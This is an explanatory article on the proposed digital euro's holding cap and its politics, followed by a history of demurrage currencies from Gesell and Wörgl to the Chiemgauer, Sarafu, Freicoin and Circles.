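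The link does not help people without bank accounts. For them the cap is as hard as M-Pesa's, and a large payment of overdue wages might not fit. The digital euro would also have an offline version that lets two phones pay each other without an internet connection. The link would not work there, because a phone with no connection cannot draw on a bank. Lawmakers also want the option of limiting offline payments to prevent money laundering, according to *EU-Abgeordnete stimmen für Digitalen Euro*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik. If a cyberattack shuts down a bank, its customers can spend only what is already in their wallets, so a low cap causes a good deal more trouble then than on an ordinary day.

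Someone with a linked bank account can pay for the same things from a wallet capped at €500 as from one capped at €3,000. This weakens a common complaint about low caps. Experts and the ECB worry that a very low limit would make the digital euro unattractive, the same article says. Fabio De Masi, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that lawmakers could make it attractive only if they were "willing to hurt banks a little", as The Sunday Guardian reported. With a lower cap, the person can hold less money safely outside the bank, which is what the cap is meant to limit.

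### Why firms would hold almost nothing

Firms may be barred from keeping any digital euros. According to Freshfields' *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), Parliament would write a near-total ban on holdings by legal persons into the law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, would leave the details to the ECB, but its text suggests that the limit could be zero. Firms would still have to accept payments, so if a shop sold a coat for €80, the money would pass through its wallet into its bank account.

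There are good reasons to treat firms differently. They hold 31% of overnight deposits, according to the ECB, and one large company can have more in the bank than a whole town. A cap low enough to constrain a manufacturer would also be easy to evade, because its owners could set up more companies and fill a wallet for each. A limit of zero prevents this, because the extra wallets couldn't hold anything either.

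It is harder for a person than for a company to get around a cap by creating new legal entities, but a person can open accounts with several banks. The Commission's proposal would let the ECB set up a central register of users' identifiers and limits, so that all of one person's wallets count towards a single cap. Kenya has no comparable register across its mobile-money companies.

The draft law also mentions payments between machines as a use the digital euro should eventually serve. A machine owned by a firm would presumably be subject to the firm's limit and have to draw the money for each purchase from a bank account.

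### Who would set the cap

Ledger Insights reported that the ECB had expected to set the holding limit, but several governments did not want to leave the decision to it. Finance ministers meeting in Copenhagen in September 2025 agreed on a procedure for setting the limit, but not on an amount. Politis' *Europe Agrees on Digital Euro Framework* presented the procedure as part of a compromise to protect financial stability.

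The Council adopted its negotiating position on 19 December 2025. Under it, the Council would set an overall ceiling on holdings by a larger majority than usual, acting on a recommendation agreed between the ECB and the Commission. The ECB would then set the actual limits below that ceiling. The Council would have to review the ceiling at least every two years, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU agrees position on the digital euro* (2025).

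Parliament adopted its own position on 9 July 2026, by 416 votes to 169 with 22 abstentions, as *Digitaler Euro im Eiltempo* reports. It wants the Commission to set the ceiling through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers granted by a law. The ECB would recommend a figure. Parliament and the Council could object to the decision but not amend it.

Both versions start with a recommendation from the ECB, but they differ in what happens if politicians can't agree. Under the Council's version, the ceiling stays where it is until enough governments vote to change it, while under Parliament's, the Commission's new ceiling takes effect unless it is blocked. A bank that wants the ceiling to stay low therefore has more reason to prefer the Council's version, and someone who wants it to rise as people get used to the digital euro has more reason to prefer Parliament's.

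Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 18 November 2026 and talked for more than 14 hours without reaching an agreement. ANSA's *Sull'euro digitale trattative Ue nella notte, ma ancora fumata nera* reports two disputes that prolonged the talks. One was whether people under sanctions that the EU does not recognise, such as the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, should have access to digital euro payments. The other was how to divide the costs between banks, payment companies and shops.

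By 2 December, negotiators had not reached a final deal and were still discussing the size of the cap, according to ABC Color's *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital* (2026). They hoped to finish before the end of the year. Austria's chamber of commerce feared that a hurried agreement would leave questions such as holding limits to later talks, Heute's *Euro wird digital* reported. Central bank staff will be the first people subject to the limit, because the ECB plans a pilot with its own employees and those of 19 national central banks from the second half of 2027.

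### Pounds, stablecoins and Sand Dollars

In their 2023 consultation paper, the Bank of England and the Treasury suggested a much higher cap of between £10,000 and £20,000 for a digital pound, which they had not decided to issue. They wanted people to be able to receive their pay in it. The lower cap would allow that for about three-quarters of people and the higher one for nearly everyone. If all of the UK's roughly 55 million adults held £20,000, the total would be £1.1 trillion, more than the euro area could hold at €3,000 each with about five times as many people.

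In November 2025 the Bank of England proposed limits on holdings of sterling stablecoins that become widely used in payments. A stablecoin is a digital token whose private issuer promises to keep its value equal to an ordinary currency, usually by holding safe assets against it. The proposed limits were £20,000 per coin for each individual and £10 million for most businesses, and the Bank invited comments until February 2026. As with a digital pound, the limits were meant to protect lending, because money that moves from a bank account into a coin no longer funds the bank's loans. The limits would apply to each coin separately, so someone with £60,000 could stay within them by splitting it across three coins. The Bank said it would lift the limits once the growth of stablecoins no longer threatened lending.

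The euro area has no such limit on stablecoins, and the ECB uses this as an argument for the digital euro. Without one, it says, frightened savers might buy dollar stablecoins. That may be true, but a cap on digital euros would not stop them from doing so. A depositor with €200,000 who had filled a digital euro wallet could put the remaining €197,000 into dollar stablecoins. The EU's rules on crypto-assets restrict the use of foreign-currency stablecoins for payments once that use grows large, but they don't restrict how many a person may own.

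The Bahamas issued the first nationwide central bank digital currency, the Sand Dollar, in October 2020, and its wallets come in tiers. A customer who shows no official identification can hold 500 Bahamian dollars and move 1,500 a month. With identification, the limits rise to 8,000 and 10,000. The basic wallet can move 36 times its balance cap in a year, and the higher tier 15 times. M-Pesa's comparable figure is 365, and a digital euro wallet with a linked bank account would have no such limit. The Bahamian tiers are mainly a defence against money laundering. They provide little evidence about bank runs, because Sand Dollars make up well under 1% of the country's currency and few people want enough of them to reach a cap.

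### Would the cap hold?

A cap might make digital euros more desirable. If the authorities ration them, savers may conclude, correctly, that they are safer than bank deposits and fill their wallets while they can. The ECB's panic scenario already assumes that every depositor does this, so the effect could not raise its estimated outflow above €699 billion. It could make a panic more likely, but the model cannot estimate by how much because it assumes that a panic happens.

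Under a holding limit, digital euros might command a premium over euros in the bank, because savers with full wallets could pay relatives or neighbours to hold money for them. As long as cash machines work, this fee should stay small, because banknotes are just as safe and people can hold as many as they like. But governments sometimes restrict cash too. During the 2015 crisis, Greeks could withdraw only €60 a day, and in those conditions savers would have had reason to pay for room in a neighbour's wallet.

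The other doubt is whether politicians would leave the cap alone. *Digitaler Euro im Eiltempo* objects that anyone with the power to limit how much money a citizen can hold can also change the limit, and M-Pesa's ceiling did rise tenfold. A rising cap would not necessarily mean that the policy had failed. The ECB argues that EU law allows only necessary and proportionate restrictions on holding public money, so the cap should rise if banks adapt and the danger shrinks. There would also be pressure to keep the cap low as well as to raise it. Europe's banks are making their case before the digital euro launches, whereas Kenya's banks were arguing against a service that was already popular, and they lost.

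The cap would be harder to defend in an emergency, because savers would demand a higher one just when raising it would do banks the most harm. Auke Zijlstra, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who opposes the project, says that under the emerging deal governments would set the ceiling and the Commission could later change it, for instance from €3,000 to €10,000 after a large cyberattack. *Digitale euro*, an article in De Dagelijkse Standaard that is also hostile to the project, reports his claim, but the negotiators have not published a text that would confirm it. That increase would raise the theoretical maximum for total holdings from about €1 trillion to €3.5 trillion. It would help fewer people than it seems to, because customers of a bank that was offline could not move their savings to use the higher limit. The Council's position would require governments to find their larger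 majority during the crisis, whereas Parliament's would let the Commission act first and leave others to stop it.

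## Gesell's decaying money and the stamp scrip of the 1930s

The digital euro's designers would let people hold public money free of charge up to a limit. The German merchant Silvio Gesell (1862–1930) wanted to let people hold as many banknotes as they liked, but charge them for every week they kept the notes.

Gesell went to Argentina at 24, lived through the country's depression around 1890 and taught himself economics. In his main book, *The Natural Economic Order* (1916), he argued that money has an unfair advantage over the goods it buys because it doesn't spoil. A farmer has to sell potatoes before they rot, and a tailor has to pay to store coats that may go out of fashion. Their customers, who hold gold or banknotes, lose nothing by waiting a month. Sellers are therefore in more of a hurry than buyers, so people with money can demand a payment for parting with it. Gesell thought this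 was the source of interest. He also thought that when trade wasn't profitable enough to cover that payment, the owners of money held it back, goods went unsold and workers lost their jobs.

Gesell wanted money that "rots like potatoes, rusts like iron, evaporates like ether", as Godschalk (2012) quotes him in *Does Demurrage Matter for Complementary Currencies?* Each note would lose a thousandth of its face value every week, which is 10 pfennigs on a 100-mark note, or 5.20 marks a year. Savers could escape the charge by depositing their notes in a bank. The bank would then pay it, so it would want to lend the notes out quickly, even at little or no interest. The state would spend the proceeds to keep the amount of money from shrinking, and would use a price index to decide how many notes to issue.

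Gesell took 25 years to find a convenient way of collecting the charge. His design of 1891 had a table printed on each note with its value in every week of the year, which made it hard for shopkeepers to give change. Gustav Simons, a baker and one of his earliest followers, suggested stamps like the discount stamps that shops then gave their customers. The holder buys a stamp from the issuer and sticks it on the note, which keeps its full value as long as no stamp is missing. In April 1919 Gesell was finance minister of a revolutionary government in Bavaria and prepared a stamped currency, but the government fell within days. No country has adopted his plan, though towns and private groups have. Gesell wanted a single national money, and according to Godschalk he gave no support to followers who started local ones.

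### Keynes's substitutes and Friedman's free money

Most economists of the time thought Gesell a crank, but John Maynard Keynes, in chapter 23 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), called him an "unduly neglected prophet" and judged that "the idea behind stamped money is sound". He thought a charge of 5.2% a year was too high for the conditions of the time and that the state could find the right rate only by trial and error.

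Keynes also thought Gesell had overlooked that money, though the easiest asset to spend at short notice, differs from other assets only in degree. He argued that if stamps made banknotes expensive to hold, people would turn to substitutes such as bank deposits, debts repayable on demand, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals.

Suppose the convenience of holding cash is worth 6% a year to a household, that of a bank deposit 5% and that of gold coins 2% (all invented figures). A charge of 5.2% a year on cash leaves it worth only 0.8%, so the household moves its money into the bank. If the state puts the same charge on deposits, the household buys gold. Gesell's plan works if a household's next best choice after cash is lending to a factory, but achieves little if it is gold. He left out bank deposits because he thought only cash was money. Later plans to tax national cash face the same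 difficulty.

Milton Friedman came to the opposite conclusion in *The Optimum Quantity of Money* (1969), where he argued that holding money should cost nothing. If bonds pay 5%, a household with $1,000 in cash gives up $50 a year, so it keeps less cash and goes to the bank more often, while firms employ people to keep their cash balances low. Their effort is individually sensible but wasteful for society, because a fall in prices would give everyone more purchasing power to hold at almost no cost. Friedman's rule was that prices should fall each year by about the real rate of interest. Cash would then gain as much purchasing power as a bond, and nobody would have a reason to avoid holding it. Paying interest on money would have the same effect.

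Whether Gesell or Friedman is right depends largely on why the money is idle. In an economy where prices adjust and people who want work can find it, holding a bigger balance is convenient and harms nobody. Gesell and Keynes had slumps in mind, when money left unspent means lost wages for someone else. The towns that issued decaying money in the 1930s were in the worst slump of the century, so they tested Gesell's idea under about the most favourable conditions it could have had.

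### From the Wära to Wörgl

German followers of Gesell made the first serious attempt at decaying money with a private currency called the Wära. In 1929 they founded a society in Erfurt to run it, and within two years more than 100 companies had joined, according to CoinsWeekly's *The Year of the Freigeld in Wörgl*. Godschalk dates the first Wära to 1926. A mining engineer, Max Hebecker, used a loan in Wära to buy and reopen a closed mine, which gave a whole town work. In 1931 the German finance minister banned emergency currencies, and Hebecker went bankrupt.

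The Wära was one of the models for Wörgl, a railway town in the Austrian Tyrol with about 4,300 inhabitants. In 1932 the town and its surroundings had some 1,500 unemployed. The town owed a bank in Innsbruck about 1.3 million schillings, and its own taxpayers were years behind with their taxes. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, followed Gesell, and in July he persuaded the town's welfare committee to issue "labour certificates". The rules, as Jeremy September (2026) sets them out in *A Sustainable Miracle?*, were these:

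- At the end of each month, the holder had to add a stamp costing 1% of the note's face value. The proceeds went to the poor.
- The local Raiffeisen Bank exchanged certificates for ordinary schillings, less a fee of 2%.
- The town's trustees deposited an ordinary schilling at the bank for every schilling of certificates issued.
- Town employees received half of their pay in certificates, and later three quarters.
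- The town accepted certificates at full value for taxes, rent, water and sewage.

The town printed 32,000 schillings' worth of notes but issued only about 12,000, of which at most about 8,000 circulated. Souvenir hunters kept the rest of the issued notes, and the town profited because nobody would ever claim the schillings backing them.

Unterguggenberger, in *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment*, put the cost of the town's relief works at well over 100,000 schillings. Workers repaired roads and built a concrete bridge, a water reservoir and a ski jump. September reports that unemployment in Wörgl fell by a quarter. Meanwhile, Austria's unemployment rate rose from 24.7% in 1932 to 27.2% in 1933, according to Ottacher's *Der Welt ein Zeichen geben* (2007). In June 1933 the mayor presented the scheme to 170 other mayors, who wanted to copy it. The central bank, which by law had the sole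 right to issue money, then banned the certificates. Wörgl withdrew them on 1 September 1933, and in November Austria's Administrative Court upheld the ban.

### Cashing in the certificates

The American economist Irving Fisher and his assistant Hans Cohrssen expected the 2% fee to be enough to keep the certificates in circulation. But it was a weak deterrent for anyone who meant to save, because two months of stamps cost as much as the fee and ordinary schillings could earn interest. Redemption also took almost no effort. A municipal secretary recalled that employees took their certificates straight downstairs to the bank and exchanged them. Someone who got three quarters of their pay in certificates lost 1.5% of it by doing this. September takes the story from a 2007 book by W. Broer, who adds that the certificates were losing favour that winter as the relief works slowed down.

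Three accounts differ on how much people cashed in. Alex von Muralt, who visited Wörgl in 1933, reported the value of the certificates redeemed by the end of March and calculated the fee from it. Broer and Alfred Hornung, a critic who wrote in 1934, gave only the income from the fee, which implies a higher total. Broer found his figure in the minutes of a council meeting, and Hornung gave the same figure for a different period.

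| Account | Income from the 2% fee | Certificates cashed in | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Muralt | 690 schillings | 34,500 schillings | July 1932 to March 1933 |
| Broer | 1,326 schillings | 66,300 schillings | Up to December 1932 |
| Hornung | 1,326 schillings | 66,300 schillings | The whole experiment |

September thinks 66,300 is perhaps the likelier figure, because it appears in two accounts and one of them rests on council minutes. But both accounts also give the figure 1,326, which suggests that they draw on a single record and that someone attached the wrong dates to it. If Hornung's dates are right, von Muralt can be right too. People would have cashed in 34,500 schillings by March and another 31,800 afterwards, when the ban was approaching and holders had to get rid of their notes anyway. If Broer's dates are right, von Muralt must be wrong, since the total can't have been higher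 in December than in March. The bank would also have been cashing in the whole circulation about every 18 days, which is hard to believe when notes were also flowing back to the tax office.

Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 12,000 schillings that the trustees held in reserve, which September calls a potential inconsistency. The figures may still be consistent, because redemptions added up over time and the reserve could be refilled. When the bank cashed in a note, a schilling left the reserve and the note left circulation. The town could spend the note again if the trustees deposited another schilling, and September says that reissuing the notes probably required more deposits. On von Muralt's figures, the trustees would have had to refill the reserve almost three times.

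That would have cost the town dearly, because it was short of schillings. September points out that the 34,500 schillings redeemed equaled 62% of the municipality's 1931 revenue, which he puts at 55,111. The mayor's report gives a total of 319,731 for the same year, including the town's share of federal and provincial taxes and a large one-off payment, and the redemptions were 11% of that. By either measure, a note that an employee cashed in on pay day saved the town nothing, because the town ended up paying that wage in ordinary money through the bank.

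The surviving records are too incomplete to establish much more than this. Deposits at the bank are recorded only for the first two months. Much of the municipal archive was lost in the Second World War, and the institute in Wörgl that keeps the remaining papers told September that the daily exchange records were destroyed in the 1960s. September doesn't read German, worked partly from translations and couldn't visit the archive. He concludes that the question of whether the scheme could have lasted will remain largely unanswered.

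It is also unclear how much of this counts as leakage. Redemption at the bank was officially allowed, and some of the people who used it must have had no choice. A grocer in Wörgl had to pay wholesalers in Innsbruck, and von Muralt mentions one wholesaler who accepted certificates for only half of a purchase. Redemptions of that kind paid for the town's imports. Those by the municipal staff who went downstairs on pay day were different, because their money left before it reached any shop. Sarafu, a more recent local currency in Kenya, limits how much its holders may redeem each month, and September thinks Wörgl would almost certainly have needed something stronger than the fee.

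*A Free Money Miracle?*, a critique in the libertarian outlet Mises Daily, predicts that the scheme would soon have ended in a bank run. It compares the reserve of 12,000 schillings with an estimated 7,000 schillings of daily trade in certificates and concludes that the reserve would have run out in days. But people trade with the same notes repeatedly and can cash each one only once until the town reissues it. At most about 8,000 schillings were in circulation, so the reserve could have covered every note. A loss of confidence would have ended the currency, but holders would still have been paid. The withdrawal in 1933 is some evidence for this, because the mayor wrote that it showed a town could wind up such a currency within eight days without loss to anyone.

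### Why the notes came back so fast

The first certificates Wörgl paid out as wages returned to the town treasury as tax payments so quickly that, according to one story, people suspected forgery. The mayor found that the certificates he paid out would reliably be back by the next pay day, ready to be used again. Admirers of Wörgl have usually credited the stamp for the experiment's results, but Greco (2002), in *Comment on the Wörgl Experiment with Community Currency and Demurrage*, thinks they would have been much the same without it.

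The timing of that first payment supports Greco. The town paid it out on 31 July, when the next stamp was presumably a month away, so people who hurried to the tax office in the following days were not yet saving anything. Later, the stamp did have some effect. Claude Bourdet, a French engineer who visited in August 1933, described residents who paid their taxes towards the end of the month, sometimes in advance, because they had certificates left over that were about to lose 1%. Paying tax early is an example of Keynes's substitutes, because the taxpayer swaps a note that loses value for a credit at the town hall that doesn't.

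The size of Wörgl's unpaid tax bill probably did more than the stamps to keep the certificates moving. Von Muralt put the arrears at 118,000 schillings, of which taxpayers had paid off 79,000. The mayor gave 83,000, of which they paid 77,327 in 1932. In the first six months, 90% of arrears payments were made in certificates. People who owed tax could use certificates at full value in the one place that was bound to take them, and keep any ordinary schillings for purchases elsewhere. They could have done the same with notes that needed no stamps. Hornung argued that the arrears were perhaps the only thing that kept the certificates moving.

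If he was right, the scheme's success would not have lasted much longer. By the mayor's figures, less than 6,000 schillings of arrears remained at the end of 1932, and September and *A Free Money Miracle?* both predict that demand for the certificates would have weakened once the debts were gone. Some demand would have remained, though. If the town had gone on collecting about 55,000 schillings a year, ordinary tax payments alone could have absorbed the whole circulation about every two months. At that rate, which is slower than once per pay day, the stamp would have started to matter.

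People who had failed for years to pay their taxes in ordinary schillings could now pay their arrears because the town's new public works put wages into the hands of people who owed it tax, or who shopped with people who did. According to the mayor, outside funding included a provincial grant of 12,000 schillings and a subsidy of 3.50 schillings per worker per day from an unemployment fund. The town was also failing to pay its bank. At the 10% rate the bank had been charging since 1931, interest on 1.3 million schillings would have come to 130,000 a year, more than the works cost.

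Ernst Bundsmann, a professor at Innsbruck, called the scheme a bluff because the town's total revenue was 4,375 schillings lower in 1932 than in 1931. The mayor replied that the town's share of federal and provincial taxes had dropped by almost 29,000 schillings, and that the 1931 total included a one-time payment of 76,425. His arithmetic is right, and it implies that the town's other income rose by about 101,000 schillings. But the arrears he reports for 1932 would account for three quarters of that rise, and they could be collected only once.

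The stamp played a small part, by giving people a reason to pay the town before their other creditors. Von Muralt wondered whether they were meanwhile falling behind with suppliers in Innsbruck and Vienna, but he found no data. There is also no sign that the stamp prevented large balances from forming. He estimated that private holders bought about 50 schillings' worth of stamps a month, which implies that they held only about 5,000 schillings in certificates on stamp day, or little more than one schilling per inhabitant. Wages paid in certificates were modest and tax debts were large, so people never had much to hoard.

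Nobody in Wörgl recorded individual payments, so how fast the notes moved between shops is unknown. *A Free Money Miracle?* cites a supporter of decaying money who estimates that they financed 2.5 million schillings of trade in a year, which would have required each note to change hands about 300 times. Dividing the 100,000 schillings of relief works by the 8,000 in circulation suggests that each note passed through the town hall about a dozen times, and even that assumes the town paid for everything in certificates.

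### American stamps

Some American towns did record payments, because their scrip required a stamp every time someone spent it. Charles Zylstra, the main promoter of the idea, introduced it in Hawarden, Iowa, in October 1932, though Anaheim, California, had tried something similar that January. In a typical scheme, the town issued a one-dollar note without a dollar to back it. For each payment, a user had to buy a two-cent stamp and stick it on the note. After 52 payments the town had collected $1.04, which let it redeem the note for a dollar and left four cents for printing.

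Gesell's followers thought that the Americans had misunderstood him, because a charge on each payment penalises spending but not hoarding. Fisher agreed, and in 1933 he published a manual, *Stamp Scrip*, to persuade towns to make stamps due on set dates rather than at each payment. Patalano (2017), in *The Gesell Connection During the Great Depression*, finds much in common between the two men's theories of money. Fisher's version charged much more than any in Europe, because he kept the American idea that the stamps should pay for the note within a year, which takes 2% a week. (Godschalk gives this rate in one place and 1% in another, but 1% would raise only half the money.) Unlike Gesell, Fisher saw the scrip as a temporary way to restart spending. He also wanted to extend the charge to bank deposits, the first substitute on Keynes's list, which would have stopped people from using them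 to avoid it.

The table gives the total cost of the stamps on one note over a year, as a share of its face value.

| Scheme | Stamp due | Note lies in a drawer | Note is spent once a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesell's plan | 0.1% a week | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Wörgl | 1% a month | 12% | 12% |
| American scrip, by date | 2% a week | 104% | 104% |
| American scrip, by payment | 2% a payment | 0% | 104% |

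Few towns followed Fisher's advice. Godschalk counts at least 133 American towns and regions that issued or planned scrip with stamps or some other form of depreciation. In 72% of them, a stamp was due at each payment. Only seven set stamps by date alone, and others combined the two, so that a stamp was due at each payment or each week.

Scrip that charged for payments rather than for idle time still circulated quickly, which is evidence against the idea that money circulates because of a charge on holding it. From surviving stamped notes, Godschalk estimates that scrip in Santa Cruz, California, changed hands about 50 times a year. In Okmulgee, Oklahoma, where the stamp cost three cents instead of two, the rate was nearly 100. Mason City, Iowa, used both kinds of stamp and had about the same rate as Santa Cruz. The ordinary dollar had a velocity of 2.19 in 1933, down from 3.42 in 1929.

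These comparisons are biased in the scrip's favor. Notes survive in useful numbers only from successful issues, and towns could sell well-used notes covered in stamps to collectors. The dollar's velocity also measures national income per dollar of money, so it leaves out many payments that a stamp would have recorded. Even so, a town's notes could change hands about once a week despite a tax on spending. Godschalk explains this with Gresham's law, under which people spend the worse money first and keep the better one if shops accept both at the same value. Scrip that is good only in one town is worse than a dollar, with or without a charge for holding it. He concludes that the rate of the charge made no visible difference to how much people used a local currency, though he concedes that hard figures are scarce.

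American cities also issued tax-anticipation scrip, which was a claim on taxes not yet collected. It bore interest, and taxpayers could use it to settle their tax bills. By Gesell's reasoning, people should have hoarded it. Loren Gatch, whose 2012 study September summarises, found that scrip usable for taxes succeeded widely, if unevenly, while other scrip had an unremarkable record. Gatch also wrote that for such a currency to work outside a crisis, the city must issue no more than it and local shops can absorb, because both have bills to pay in national money, and local taxes must be large enough to create steady demand. Gatch warned that taxpayers would use the scrip for their taxes and hoard their dollars, as people in Wörgl seem to have done with their schillings.

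None of the decaying currencies of the 1930s lasted. The authorities in Germany and Austria stopped them. In the United States, where there was no ban, towns generally closed their schemes once they had redeemed the first issue, and the last scrip that needed a stamp at each payment appeared around 1939.

The WIR, which two Swiss followers of Gesell founded in December 1934, has survived. It is a system of credit accounts between businesses, modelled on German associations whose members could not exchange their credits for marks. It has never charged for holding an account balance, though its board discussed doing so in the late 1940s. Between 1938 and 1948 it also issued stamped five-franc notes that cost 2% a month to hold, which Godschalk judges a failure. According to figures that September cites, by 2009 the WIR had 68,000 member businesses and a turnover equivalent to 1.6 billion Swiss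 francs. Comparing it with Wörgl is a little unfair, since the Austrian central bank stopped the Wörgl certificates after 13 months.

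## Local and crypto currencies that lose value over time today

The Chiemgauer is a regional currency in south-eastern Bavaria with a holding charge modelled partly on Wörgl's. It started in 2003 at a Waldorf school in Prien, where 30 parents and teachers used it for their shopping. Gelleri (2024), in *Chiemgauer-Verein wählt neuen Vorstand*, reports more than 4,800 members, 400 firms that accept the currency, and a turnover of about five million Chiemgauer a year. These figures are not independent, because Christian Gelleri founded the currency and now chairs the association that runs it.

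### A small charge for holding, a larger one for leaving

One Chiemgauer costs one euro, and the issuer keeps the euros as backing. Shoppers can't change Chiemgauer back into euros, but firms can for a 5% fee. According to Chiemgauer e.V.'s *Jahresverzeichnis 2026/27*, the scheme keeps 2% and the other 3% goes to local clubs and projects, which the shoppers choose.

At first, anyone holding a note had to buy a stamp for 2% of its value every quarter. *Why Demurrage?* (Godschalk, 2011) reports that Gelleri said he chose 8% a year because it gave a round sum per quarter and lay between Gesell's 5.2% and Wörgl's 12%. Holders now have to renew their notes every half-year. Between renewals a note keeps its full face value, so the whole charge falls on whoever has it at the end of June or December. Someone who gets a note in the last week of June therefore has a reason to spend it quickly, while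 someone who gets one in July has no such reason for months.

Firms can also hold Chiemgauer in accounts, where the charge is 0.018% a day from the 91st day, or about 6.6% over a full year. A firm with 1,000 Chiemgauer in its account would pay 50 to cash them out. If it kept them, it would pay nothing for 90 days and then 0.18 a day, so the holding charge would take just over a year to reach 50. The exit fee is therefore much stronger than the holding charge, which most firms with accounts never pay because they spend the money within the quarter.

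The fee for cashing out gives firms a good reason to look for local suppliers. A grocer who makes €10 of profit on €100 of sales would lose half that profit by cashing out the full €100. The organic market in Prien took in more than 50,000 Chiemgauer in a year and spent them again, though its manager said she had to think about where to spend them.

Many firms can't do that, because their wholesalers want euros. According to Gelleri's press release, Gelleri and Stodder (2021) estimated in *Chiemgauer Complementary Currency* that each Chiemgauer changes hands about three times before a firm turns it back into euros. If so, firms cash out about a third of what they take in, or some 1.7 million a year on a turnover of five million.

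The donations to clubs offer a rough check. OVB online's *Über 650000 Euro ausgeschüttet* (2018) reported that they had passed €650,000 by December 2018, and by 2024 they had passed €850,000. Clubs get 3% of each exchange, so another €200,000 in about five years implies that people bought around 1.3 million Chiemgauer a year. If the amount in circulation was steady, firms cashed out about as much, or just over a quarter of turnover. Both estimates are crude, but in both, most payments stay inside the system and the whole stock leaves about twice a year. That stock was 644,000 Chiemgauer in December 2018, when 535 firms accepted the currency. All of Germany's regional currencies together had only about €200,000 in circulation in 2006.

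### Sarafu's limit on redemption

Sarafu, a Kenyan currency, limits how much holders can cash out instead of charging them to do so. Grassroots Economics, a non-profit, developed it from paper vouchers that traders in a poor district of Mombasa began using in 2013. People pay each other through a menu on an ordinary phone, much as they do with M-Pesa. Sarafu spread quickly during the pandemic, when the Red Cross promoted it, and about 40,000 people had used it by the middle of 2021. Holders were charged 2% a month, enough to take more than a fifth of an idle balance in a year.

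Grassroots Economics used donors' money to redeem Sarafu for shillings, and one account puts the limit at 50% of a holder's balance each month. That looks severe, but it does little to a shop with steady takings. Suppose a shopkeeper takes 10,000 Sarafu a month and wants only shillings:

- In the first month she holds 10,000 and redeems 5,000.
- In the second she holds 15,000 and redeems 7,500.
- In the third she holds 17,500 and redeems 8,750.

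Her redemptions keep rising towards 10,000 a month, which is everything she takes in. The limit keeps one month's takings permanently in Sarafu, where she pays the 2% holding charge on them, or 200 a month. The rule slows a sudden rush to redeem, and it would protect the donors' fund from being emptied in a day, but in the long run it allows as much to be redeemed as having no limit would. A fixed ceiling in shillings would have worked differently, because it wouldn't have grown with her balance.

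Shopkeepers reacted by taking less Sarafu and raising their prices in it, which is sensible when a currency is hard to turn into stock. A shop that asks for half of each bill in shillings has enough to pay its wholesaler. A shop that charges 125 Sarafu for goods worth 100 shillings has in effect marked the currency down by 20%, even if the official rate stays at one to one. The customer pays this markdown, which is four times the Chiemgauer's exit fee. An operator who looked only at balances and redemptions would miss this cost because it appears only in shop prices.

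Grassroots Economics has since moved from a single shared currency to vouchers that local groups issue against their own goods and services. A holder who no longer wants a voucher can at least ask the issuing group for something it offers, such as maize or a haircut.

### Freicoin

Freicoin has no issuer to redeem it and no limit on selling it. Two admirers of Gesell, Mark Friedenbach and Jorge Timón, released it in December 2012 as a modified copy of Bitcoin. Their software deducts one part in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) of every balance each time the network adds a block of transactions to its ledger.

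Nobody has to collect the charge, because the software deducts it when the owner spends the coins. The ledger records how many coins a payment delivered and at which block. The software multiplies that amount by (1 − 2⁻²⁰)ⁿ, where n is the number of blocks since the payment. A block arrives about every ten minutes, so after a year n is about 52,560 and 1,000 coins are reduced to 951. This 4.9% loss is close to Gesell's 5.2%.

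The lost coins go back into circulation as a reward for miners, who run the computers that secure the ledger. The design fixes the total at 100 million coins, so decay frees about 95 coins per block for miners for as long as the network runs. (In the first three years, most of the new coins went to a foundation that was meant to give them away.) A holder who does nothing therefore loses 4.9% of their share of the total each year. The same would happen to holders of an ordinary cryptocurrency if its supply grew by about 5.1% a year and all the new coins went to miners. Decay with recycling has the same effect as inflation, but it is easier to see because the number in the wallet falls.

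Freicoin's price rose during the 2013 rush into small cryptocurrencies, then lost nearly all of its value, and exchanges dropped it. The holding charge probably doesn't explain the failure, since hundreds of coins without one failed in the same years. A charge of 4.9% a year is also small for a coin whose price can move by that much in an afternoon. Speculators could sell Freicoin for bitcoin whenever they liked, but it never had a network of shops, so people had almost nowhere to spend it.

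### Circles and its ceiling

Circles, which the software developer Martin Köppelmann and others launched in October 2020, gives every member the same income. It resembles the PoPCoin proposal of Zhang and colleagues, but unlike PoPCoin, it has been used. In the current version, from 2025, each member can create one coin an hour, and all balances shrink by 7% a year. The first version had much the same effect, but it raised everyone's income by 7% a year instead of shrinking balances.

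The software applies the 7% in daily steps of about 0.01987%. If a member collects the income and never spends it, their balance therefore levels off at 24/0.0001987, or about 120,800 coins. It reaches about 8,500 after one year, 62,000 after ten and 107,000 after thirty. Anyone with more than 120,800 coins loses more than they create. For example, someone who has earned 500,000 coins from others loses about 35,000 in the next year and creates only 8,766.

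Members also have to claim their income, and the software lets them claim at most the last two weeks' worth. Coins not claimed in that time are never created. This works like an expiry date and stops abandoned accounts from filling up.

To stop people from collecting several incomes through fake accounts, Circles gives every member a personal coin, which others accept only if they have marked that member as trusted. When a member pays a stranger, the software looks for a chain of people who trust one another and swaps coins along it. Fake accounts can still create coins, but the coins are useless unless a real member vouches for the account. The protection depends on members' judgement about whom to trust, and those who vouch out of generosity or for payment can weaken it.

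Circles lacked shops that accepted it. In Berlin, where its founders focused their early efforts, a cooperative recruited cafés and other small businesses and gave them euros for some of the Circles they collected. Part of the demand for Circles was therefore demand for the subsidy. A café can pay its staff and coffee supplier in Circles only if they also have somewhere to spend them. Decay doesn't solve that problem, and it reduces the value of people's coins while they wait for a solution.

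### Does decay make money move faster?

Chiemgauer e.V. says that its currency circulates three times as fast as the euro because holders have to renew the notes. Velocity is a year's turnover divided by the average amount in circulation. The Chiemgauer's velocity was 10.6 in 2009, against about 3.5 for the D-Mark in 2000, the last figure for Germany alone before the euro. Other estimates for the Chiemgauer range from 4.3 to 6.4, which is 2.4 to 3.2 times the euro's velocity in the same years. The ratio was 2.4 in the year of the highest estimate and 2.9 in the year of the lowest, so the euro slowed down proportionally more than the Chiemgauer did.

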